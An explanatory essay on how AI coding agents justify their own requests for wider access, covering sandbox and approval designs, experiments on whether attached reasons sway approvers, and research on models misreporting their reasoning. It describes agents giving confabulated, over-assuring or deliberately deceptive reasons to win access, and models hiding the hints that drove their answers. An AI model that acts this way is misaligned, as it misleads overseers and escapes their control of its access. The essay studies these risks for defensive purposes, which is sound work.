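# Risks of AI agents explaining and justifying their own requests for access

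## What does an agent say when it asks for more access?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by acting on a computer. Unlike a chatbot that suggests why a software test fails, a coding agent opens the files, edits them, runs the test again and reads the result. Few people want such a program to have free use of their whole machine, so the software around the model sets limits. When the agent runs into a limit, it can stop and ask for more access. The request usually includes a reason to grant it, and in many products the agent writes that reason itself.

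### Tools, sandboxes and permissions

A language model alone only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns that text into action. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's task, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are operations the program can perform, such as running a command. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its parameters. The program carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model replies with a message.

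OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide for Codex users, describes two separate controls on those calls. The sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's commands can touch, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. With the usual settings on a user's own machine, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or reach the network. The model's prompt includes information about these limits. According to Bolin, the first items Codex puts there include a description of the sandbox, instructions on when to ask for permission and a list of writable folders.

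According to Anthropic's guide to permissions for Claude Code, its coding agent, instructions to the model affect what it attempts, while the surrounding software controls what it may do. So an agent can't widen its access directly through anything it writes. The text matters because of its effect on the approver, the person or reviewing model that decides on the request.

An agent makes a capability request when it asks, during a task, for access it does not yet have. The grant is the access it gets in reply, either for one action or as a standing permission. The reach of a grant is everything the agent could do with it, which may be much more than the one action it proposes. The stated reason is the agent's own explanation of why it needs the access.

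### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent can write only in the project folder and has no network access. It runs the test, and the error output names a missing package, a bundle of code that somebody else has published for reuse. The agent tries the install command. That fails too, because the installer cannot reach the online registry where the packages are. The agent then submits the install command again, this time with a request for more access, and writes:

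"I need network access to install a missing test package. Nothing else will change."

The program pauses and shows the user the request. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a reference for developers who build their own interfaces to Codex, lists these optional fields for such a request: a reason, the command, the folder it would run in, and a proposed rule for similar future commands. The user can accept once, accept for the rest of the session, accept and adopt the rule, decline, or cancel. If the user accepts, the command runs and its output goes back to the model.

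Those two short sentences contain four claims, and different parties are in a position to check them.

| Claim | Words in the example | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the action does | "install a missing test package" | The user or the software, by reading the command; its full effects show only when it runs |
| Why the agent needs it | "I need", "missing" | The user can check that the package is missing; nobody can read the agent's motive off the screen |
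| How far the access reaches | "network access" | The software that enforces the sandbox |
| How risky it is | "Nothing else will change" | Nobody completely in advance; someone who inspects the package can check part of it |

The agent's claim of need combines two claims. The first is that the project lacks the package and the test cannot run without it. The error output confirms that the package is missing, and a programmer could judge whether the test needs it, perhaps by noticing that the test would run just as well with something already installed. The second claim is that the missing package led the agent to ask. Evidence about the project does not settle this, because a good reason for the request may not be the reason the agent made it.

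"Network access" can refer to different levels of access. OpenAI's guide describes one configuration in which commands have unrestricted outbound access once the network is on, and another in which they can reach only a list of permitted destinations. A reader might picture a single connection to a package registry when the phrase refers to unrestricted access.

Whether "I need network access" accurately describes the access an agent would receive also depends on which permissions the system lets it request. In December 2025, a change to the Codex source code titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead* replaced a yes-or-no switch for extra access with a setting that had two values, default and escalated. Its description mentions finer gradations as a future possibility. Under that design, an agent that lacked only network access had to request escalation,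 which meant running the command outside the sandbox and so also removed the limits on writing files. OpenAI's current developer reference includes narrower requests, such as a prompt that names the network host and an experimental field for access to particular files.

### Why "nothing else will change" can be false

The last sentence of the example is the weakest, and it can be wrong even if the agent intends no harm. An ordinary installation tends to change more than the agent has named, because the installer may also update the project's list of dependencies and fetch other packages that the first one requires.

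Installing a package can also run code. Several package systems let a publisher include scripts that the installer runs on the user's machine. Installers differ on whether they run these scripts without asking, and this can also depend on the version and the user's settings, so the user can't know from the words "install a package" whether a script will run. A script that runs can do whatever the command's access permits. Typically it compiles a component for the user's machine, but a malicious script could read files and send them elsewhere, using the network access the user has just approved for the download.

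An agent that expects to make only one change might sincerely write "Nothing else will change." But that is a prediction about other people's code, which the agent has probably not read. To support it, someone would have to inspect the package and its dependencies, or tell the installer to skip their scripts. Comparing the files before and after installation would catch some changes, but only after they had happened, and it would not show what a script had sent over the network.

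### "Always allow"

The example so far has assumed a grant for one command. Products also offer standing permissions, which create a much wider gap between the action the agent proposes and what the grant allows.

Anthropic's guide shows a typical prompt, in which Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, a command that runs a JavaScript project's tests. Besides "Yes" and "No", the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers every command that begins with those two words. Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the project's repository.

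A rule of the same form for the install example would be `npm install *`. The agent's stated reason is one missing test package, but the rule would let it install any package, at any time and for any other reason. Anthropic's Claude Code offers the lasting option only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow, and the saved rule covers no more than the prompt named. That guards against a hidden rule, but the user still has to work out what the asterisk allows.

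Some users evidently don't realize how much they are allowing, or don't mind. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Python is a general programming language, so such a rule permits more or less anything a program can do.

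### Where the sentence comes from

Developers partly decide how an agent words its requests. In the Codex code change of December 2025, the standing instructions require the model to include "a short, 1 sentence explanation" of why it needs escalated permissions, in a parameter named "justification". They give installing packages as an example of a command that needs the network. If an important command fails because of the sandbox, the model must resubmit it with a justification, without messaging the user first. The explanation therefore arrives with the request, and a user who wants to discuss it has to interrupt. OpenAI later reworded the instruction so that the model asks the user a short question, such as whether to download and install the project's dependencies, which requests consent but doesn't necessarily give a reason.

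The software treats the justification as optional free text, and one of the automated tests in the same code change fills it with "because tests". The field therefore guarantees at most that some text is present, and the accuracy of that text depends on the model.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that the model can include a description of what a command does when it calls the tool for running commands. The documented example pairs the command `npm test` with the description "Run test suite", and a nearly identical line appears above the command in the sample permission prompt. Unlike the Codex justification, which is a claim about need, this description is a claim about the action, and it is easier to verify because the command is directly below it. However, a user who cannot read the command has to rely on the model's paraphrase.

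Adom, a smaller vendor, makes software that relays an agent's commands to a user's desktop. It goes further by requiring the agent to give a one-sentence reason with every call that needs permission. The prompt shows that sentence word for word after the label "The AI says:". If the agent gives no reason, the prompt reads "(no reason given)", and Adom advises a cautious user to decline. The label at least tells the user that the words are the agent's, but the rule also encourages the agent to produce a reason every time, whether or not it has a good one.

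### How products ask, and what users cannot see

These examples come from vendors' descriptions of their own products. In an outside study, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, then tested five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), Codex, and ChatGPT in chat mode and in agent mode. For each product, they opened a new account, granted a few permissions, assigned tasks under each available setting, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

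The proposals and the commercial products handle permissions differently. Twelve of the 21 proposals try to spare the user from specifying permissions directly. Six let people state their rules in ordinary language, five predict suitable permissions from the task and its context, and one extrapolates from the user's earlier decisions. Only three rely on asking the user to approve or deny actions as they come up. This is the normal method among the five commercial products, four of which interrupt the user with a prompt at least some of the time and offer a fixed menu of answers. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action governed by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance.

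The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine. It had no permission settings, and it took actions, such as opening Gmail, without asking for the approval that chat mode required. A user accustomed to prompts in chat mode might assume that nothing sensitive was happening in agent mode because it showed none.

Other gaps concerned how long a permission lasts. Claude Cowork asks before it deletes files in a folder, and its prompt indicates that the permission ends when the user starts a new task. Michael and Roesner found that the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when they reopened it. The only ways they found to withdraw it permanently were using operating-system controls, where those exist, or uninstalling the app. Here the product's own notice was misleading, so parts of a request other than the agent's stated reason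 can also be wrong.

Users also could not easily see who was deciding. Codex has an explicit setting, off by default, that hands approvals to a reviewing model for every tool in the session. Michael and Roesner found that the products offered either frequent prompts or automatic review with little transparency, and they argue that the prompts can create an appearance of control that users do not have. Because the products are closed, the researchers could not inspect their internal rules. Their walkthrough covers two companies in late May and early June 2026. It records what the interfaces did but does not measure what ordinary users understood.

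Michael and Roesner's survey classifies systems by how users specify permissions, how software derives its internal rules from those choices, and how it enforces them. The classification has no category for the explanation that accompanies a request. The surveyed proposals that treat the agent as a threat mostly cover well-meaning agents that make mistakes or follow instructions an outsider has planted in their data. The proposals largely do not address agents that argue badly or dishonestly for their own access.

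### Three ways a stated reason can mislead

Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one did or wants something, given without access to the real cause. In the install example, the agent might say it asked for more access because a package was missing, when it actually asked because of the standing instruction to resubmit blocked commands with more access. The package may well be missing, but the agent's explanation of why it asked would still be false.

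Over-assurance means telling the user that a request is safer, narrower or easier to undo than the agent has grounds to say. For example, an agent over-assures the user if it asks to install a package and says "Nothing else will change" without having examined what the installation does, even if the package turns out to be harmless.

An agent deceives deliberately when it gives a reason it believes is false in order to get access. For example, it might say it needs network access for the missing package when it intends to use the network for something else.

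A user cannot tell from the request alone whether it reflects confabulation, over-assurance or deception, since the words may be identical. To detect confabulation, a researcher can change the suspected cause and see whether the stated reason changes with it. To detect over-assurance, the researcher can compare the agent's promise with what the agent had looked at. Identifying deception requires some evidence that the agent had the truth available and wrote something else to win approval.

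## Do reasons attached to a request change what people approve?

A misleading reason does harm only if it affects the approver's decision. Reasons might make people approve more requests, good and bad alike. They might also make people better or worse at telling good requests from bad ones. A reason that raises approval across the board helps the agent finish its work but doesn't help the user decide. Most of the research measures only approval rates.

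Much of that research is older than AI agents. Psychologists tested reasons attached to requests for small favors in the 1970s, and security researchers later tested the reasons shown when phone apps request access to a user's camera or location.

### An empty reason at the copying machine

The best-known experiment is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In a university library in New York, an experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use the copying machine to let the experimenter go first with either 5 or 20 pages. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing because everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if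 the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favor | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favors but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favor when it comes with a reason, and that they pay attention to what the reason means only when agreeing takes effort. An agent can also give an empty reason, such as the "because tests" in Codex's automated test.

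In the library, large favors took more effort to agree to than small ones because they meant a longer wait. Clicking "approve" takes the same effort whether the agent wants to read one file or use the whole network. If the result is right, people could therefore treat a request with very large consequences like a small favor.

The same paper includes an experiment on written requests, which are closer to what an agent sends. Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless five-question survey to 80 people in Manhattan, half of them physicians and half picked at random from the phone book. They expected more replies when the cover letter had a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature. Among the physicians, 55% replied to the familiar form and 32% to the unfamiliar one, but in the phone book group 20% replied to the familiar form and 37% to the unfamiliar one. The researchers concluded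 afterwards that they had misjudged which letters the phone book group was used to. They may be right, but this explanation only weakly supports their theory because they proposed it after seeing the data.

The copying-machine study used very small groups, and one of its two experimenters knew the hypothesis. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, used the published table to calculate how uncertain the differences were. Across small and large favors, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty one and 62.5% when given the real one. The empty reason's gain of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily have produced it. For small favors alone, the gain is 33 points with a standard error of 14, which just passes the usual test for significance. But with groups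 of 15, only a huge difference could have passed, and the researchers had many comparisons to choose from. The claim that the empty reason works for small favors and not for large ones has even weaker support, because the two gains differ by 33 points with a standard error of 19.

A partial replication, Folkes (1985), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also conflicted with the original. It ran four studies with the same method. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling really sick. Both requests included a reason, so people responding only to form should have agreed to them equally often. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the 1978 pattern. As Gelman points out, Folkes changed some of the wording, so this is not an exact replication. Langer and her co-authors replied that people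 are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

The claim that became famous is much stronger. Gelman quotes a business book that treats "because" as a magic word, and an article in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that almost any statement in the form of an explanation succeeded. In the study, about three quarters of the people given the empty reason for a large favor refused. The evidence is too thin to show that empty justifications work on approvers, but it is a reason to test whether they do.

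### Reasons on phones

A phone app requesting camera access is in much the same position as an AI agent requesting network access. The operating system asks the user for permission, and the developer may add a sentence explaining why the app needs it. On an iPhone, that sentence appears inside the system's own dialog, while on Android the developer can put it on a separate screen of their own design.

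According to *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025), Tan and colleagues (2014) found that iPhone users tended to approve permission requests more often when the developer gave an explanation, even a meaningless one. This resembles the copying-machine result, but the setting is much closer to an agent's request for access.

*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested permission requests on 473 people recruited online, using working mockups of Android apps. Each participant used four apps, with a goal for each, such as holding a conference call, and each task ended at a permission request. Every app had four versions, in which the request came either at launch or when a feature needed the access, and either with or without a reason. Each reason began "This app requires access to your", named the resource, such as the camera or contacts, and gave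 a realistic purpose.

Giving a reason multiplied the odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) by 2.73. The resulting change in the approval rate depends on the starting rate. When an app asked at launch without giving a reason, participants approved 74% of the time, or odds of a little under 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.73 gives a little under 8 to 1, or about 89% approval. When the app gave a reason and asked at the moment it needed access, approval rose to 92%.

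Many participants had not taken in the reason. When the researchers asked them to recall it, 49% of the answers were at least partly right and 45% were unrelated. The effect on approval remained when the researchers analyzed only the people who had recalled at least one reason correctly, so it doesn't come solely from people who failed to read. In addition, 37% of participants wrongly thought that the operating system had written the reason. They may have taken a developer's argument for its own app as information from a neutral party. The researchers suggested putting the app's name and the word "says" before the text, much as Adom does with "The AI says:".

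Participants also reported feeling better informed when they saw a reason, but the experiment could not test whether they were. The researchers had chosen a reasonable purpose for every request, and none of the apps was designed to misuse the access. The study can show that reasons raise approval, but not whether they would have raised it as much for an app that gave a false reason.

The mockups contained no real personal data, which could have made people more willing to approve requests. Cao (2020) recorded the permission decisions that 1,780 participants in ten countries made on their own phones over 30 days. Here, too, users refused requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one, and the difference remained after adjustment for other factors. They were also more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. However, the explanations were not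 randomly assigned, and developers who explain their requests may also make apps that people trust more.

None of this settles whether the content of a reason matters or only its presence. A 2025 experiment by Elbitar and colleagues addresses that question more directly. They collected reasons from popular Android apps, broke them into typical phrases and recombined the phrases into 320 prompts. Each of 960 participants saw four prompts and chose whether to allow or deny access. Every prompt gave a reason, so the experiment compares different wordings.

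Giving a more specific reason made little difference to approval. Some prompts named a purpose, such as scanning documents, while others said only that the app needed the permission "to work correctly". The odds of approval were 1.12 times as high with the specific reason, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. They caution that their design may have missed a small effect.

A promise had a clearer effect. Adding the sentence "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" to a prompt multiplied the odds of approval by 1.43. For the plainest prompt in the experiment, that is a rise from about 64% to about 72%. Participants could not check the promise, and the prompt included no evidence for it. A reminder that the user could change the permission later multiplied the odds by 1.28.

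The content of the text therefore does affect approvals, but on these figures a developer would gain more of them by adding a promise than by stating the purpose precisely. The promise is the closest thing in the phone research to an agent's "Nothing else will change", which suggests that over-assurance could win approvals even when nothing backs it up.

The same experiment gives another reason to distrust people's sense of being informed. Some prompts referred readers to the privacy policy on the developer's website for more information. That sentence did not mention the permission and had no link, yet participants who saw it felt better informed. Polite wording ("We would like" access) reduced the odds of approval by 29% compared with an impersonal phrasing. The researchers suspect it may have made the permission sound optional.

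These effects are modest. The wording, together with participants' privacy concerns and past experience, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their choices. Each participant also saw only four prompts, whereas a coding agent may show someone dozens in an afternoon. Only 16% of the 2,569 requests that Elbitar and colleagues examined in real Android apps for their 2021 study came with a reason. By contrast, some agents must give a reason with every request, which may cause reasons to lose whatever influence they had when they were unusual.

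### Can people tell a sound reason from an unsound one?

A developer writes one reason for all users, but a language model can write a new one for each request and fit it to the user's task. It can justify a bad request as fluently as a good one. How well people detect misleading reasons is a separate question from whether being given a reason makes them more likely to agree.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news headlines and trivia. The 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. One group got only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false". The other group also got an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. For the headlines, the researchers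 had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", so it argued for the wrong answer as well as the right one. Every participant received both honest and deceptive feedback.

Even without an explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation increased the first effect by roughly 0.3 points and the second by roughly 0.7.

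Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations shifted ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or surprising. Another possible reason is that most people already lean toward the right answer, which leaves much more room on the scale for a deceptive explanation to move their ratings than for an honest one. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it does not establish that lies are inherently more convincing.

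Participants did give less credit to explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that the stated grounds did not support the conclusion. This would protect someone approving access requests against some bad reasons but not others. "I need network access because this test is important" should raise doubts, since important tests can run offline. "I need network access because the package is missing" makes sense as an argument even if the package is already installed, so the approver would have to check the machine to find the error.

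Participants took a short test of whether they reflect before giving the obvious answer, and their scores made no reliable difference to how much deceptive feedback swayed them. Trust in AI made people more responsive to a verdict given without an explanation, but it did not account for the additional influence of an explanation.

The length of an explanation can also mislead people. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Codex's instruction to keep a justification to one sentence limits this effect, whether or not that was the intent.

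Judging whether a headline is true is different from approving a command. The participants had no task of their own to finish and usually couldn't check the answer on the spot, whereas a programmer with the project open can check some of what an agent says. Danry and colleagues also filtered the explanations, keeping those that stayed closest to the headline and were least repetitive. But GPT-3 wrote far less well than the models that run today's agents, so a model can probably deceive people more effectively than these explanations did.

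### How people respond when an agent asks

The largest experiment on agent approvals appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

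Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is that people stop reading after many harmless prompts. But people who get through 50 prompts in one session may also click faster to begin with, which could explain some of the drop. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command.

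Anthropic also does not report whether the testers saw any explanation from the agent, so the experiment shows that most people missed a dangerous request but not whether the agent's words contributed. If the model had written a harmless-looking description above the dangerous command, some testers may have believed it and skipped the command. If there was no description, the testers failed to read the command properly, and the agent's reasons played no part.

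Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells Claude Code. It published these results in the announcement that made auto mode, in which a model reviews each action in place of the user, the default for most of its subscription plans. In the same announcement, Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic reports that the reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The model missed 6 commands that the testers had refused, and another 110 got past both the model and the testers.

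Willison (2026), an outside reader, found the human side of the comparison easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post with the same title as the announcement, he agrees that constant confirmation requests wear people out and that auto mode is the better choice. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. The 13.6% figure also needs independent confirmation because it comes from one company's test environment, but it is so low that it would have to be badly wrong before human review looked reliable.

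Anthropic also reports that, in real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier company figure. The high rate doesn't show by itself that users are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands, and a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that share deserved approval. It is troubling only alongside the experiment, in which most people approved when they should have refused.

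The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do sometimes push back on what an agent writes. But a plan comes at a natural pause, describes the whole job, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Rejecting it may also mean only that the user wants a change. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one technical step. Any of these differences might explain the gap between 39% and 3%, so the gap does not show that a longer or better reason would make people examine a permission prompt more closely. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so users in those sessions have no permission request, and no reason for one, to consider.

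### Keeping the words the same

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people outside the software industry. Her 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant tried to take 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

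Yan compared three ways of handling approvals. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a reviewing model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participants. A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each. All three groups saw the same plain description of each action, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", with the data, recipient or amount involved and no recommendation to approve.

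| Overreach action | Approved, user decides everything | Approved, model screens first | Approved, user sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
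| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Within each arrangement, people approved the airport call far more often than the public post, so their approval depended on what the action was. But between a third and three quarters of them, depending on the arrangement, let the assistant read private messages it didn't need, even without a persuasive argument for doing so.

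People also gave quite different answers to the same words under different arrangements. Those who had set rules approved the most, and 81% of the rules they set were "ask me first". Perhaps having a rule made them feel the matter was already under control, but Yan cannot say why they approved more. The third column includes only requests that a participant's own rule sent back for a decision, so the groups are not directly comparable in that column.

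Participants also often approved requests they had earlier said they would never allow. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about possible actions, including one in which the assistant decides to look through their financial accounts to help them budget. In the group that set rules, participants who had answered "never" to an example later faced the matching request 56 times and approved it 24 times. Approval may have been easier because the day was fictional and had no real consequences for them, and some may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case.

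The experiment is mainly useful here as a baseline, because it shows how much approval varies between actions and between arrangements when the description stays neutral and constant. An experiment that changed the wording would have to separate its effect from differences of this size.

### What practitioners say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

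The 47.7% figure is self-reported, and people tend to describe their own habits favorably. If nearly half of practitioners really read each request carefully, it is hard to see why so few of Anthropic's testers stopped a clearly dangerous one. The two groups were different people doing different work, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the contrast is a good reason to treat 47.7% as an upper estimate.

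In the survey, 67.3% of respondents said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task, and 63.6% said they look harder at one they did not expect. A stated reason could have a lot of influence here, because it usually connects a surprising action to the task. Suppose an agent that is fixing a test asks to read a folder of old invoices. Without an explanation, the request looks out of place. If the agent adds that the test uses sample data from those invoices, the request appears to fit, and an approver who was relying on fit has lost the warning sign. If the explanation is true, however, it has prevented a mistaken refusal.

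In the survey, 62.6% of practitioners said they had doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed. One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different from what they expected. When an agent asks to delete something, the same person asks why and, even if the deletion is justified, prefers to do it by hand rather than approve the request.

But acting on doubt takes time. About two thirds of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning trace, logs or history of steps, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of time, tiredness or its length. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing and shipping the work once it passed a test. A trace is much longer than the one sentence attached to a request. Salerno and colleagues did not measure whether people who give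 up on the trace still read the sentence, which would make it more influential, or skip both.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the agent's stated reason while keeping the action, the access and the prompt the same. The phone experiments vary the reason, but the requests come from apps rather than agents. The agent experiments vary the length of the session or the permission system, and the wording of the requests is either constant or unreported. Yan lists changes in the wording of actions as future work, and Salerno and colleagues say that earlier research had not examined how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

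Reasons probably raise approval of agents' requests too. They did so on phones, both in an experiment and in everyday use, and nothing about agents would prevent the same effect. Its size is much harder to predict. A programmer, unlike a phone user, can read the command as well as the reason, though someone on the fiftieth prompt of the day may read neither. On the other hand, an agent can write a reason that fits the user's task exactly. The phone figures therefore may not hold for agents, and it would be wrong to blame the agent's wording for the 86% of testers who missed Anthropic's dangerous command.

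An experiment could settle much of this by showing people identical requests with no reason, an empty reason, a true one, a plausible false one, or one that makes an unsupported promise of safety. Some of the requests would have to be ones that a careful person should refuse. If a reason raised approval of good requests from 90% to 97% and left approval of bad ones at 60%, it would help the user. If it also raised approval of bad requests to 80%, the user would refuse fewer good requests but approve a third more harmful ones. A study that counted only approvals would show an increase in both cases.

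Anthropic's experiment already had most of what is needed to test whether reasons change what people approve, including over a thousand testers, sessions long enough for attention to fade, and a way to show a dangerous command without running it. The remaining step would be to randomize the sentence above the command and publish the approval rate for each version.

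## Can an agent give a false reason without meaning to deceive?

Psychologists had studied confabulation in people for decades before anyone asked a language model for its reasons.

### People who misreport their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

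In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence later answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

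Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than looking inward. In one supporting study, students read a passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Because the two groups gave such similar answers, the readers' answers probably didn't come from inner observation. On this theory, people can still be right about their reasons, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

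The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics later objected to the statistics in several of the studies, and a reanalysis of related work found signs that people have some access to their reasons. The stocking result is a pattern across a group, so it can't show that any particular shopper's explanation was false.

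Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect false reasons given by individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned later. Their reasons for the rejected faces were as confident and detailed as their reasons for the faces they had chosen. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blond woman. Others praised a smile when the face they were holding was solemn, so their reasons sometimes still reflected the original choice.

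The researchers called this choice blindness, and it occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people tasting jam and smelling tea detected no more than a third of the swaps.

### How a model comes to write a reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a series of layers. These compute long lists of numbers, called activations, and finally a probability for every possible next token. In the install example, the request may have resulted from the error about the missing package, the standing instruction to resubmit blocked commands, a phrase in a file the agent had read, or some combination of these.

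The model writes its justification the same way it wrote the request, by predicting words that fit the text. Nothing in this process makes it check what caused the request. The text contains every possible cause but doesn't record which one mattered. The model also learned to explain things from people's explanations, in which programmers ask for network access because a package is missing. It will tend to give that reason whether or not it is the true one, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students could guess the effect of a description they had never read.

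However, a model can draw on activations from earlier tokens while writing later ones, so it could in principle report its earlier computation accurately. Whether models do so is an empirical question.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a clear case of a model misreporting how it reached an answer. Researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59. They found that two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit, combined to give 95. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people but had to find its own way of doing it. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the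 model computes, so it cannot completely rule out a hidden carrying step.

Another case in the same research looks more like an agent defending a request. Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily do, and the user suggested an answer. Claude worked backward from that answer and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it.

### Planted hints

Tracing takes hours of human effort even for a short prompt. An easier test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that an expert favors B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. Turpin's team attributed answers to authority figures or arranged example questions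 so that the right answers fell in a pattern. The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

More recent tests use reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such models with six kinds of hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. Young then used Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint to test 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions.

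| Model | Tested by | Hint-driven answers that disclosed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
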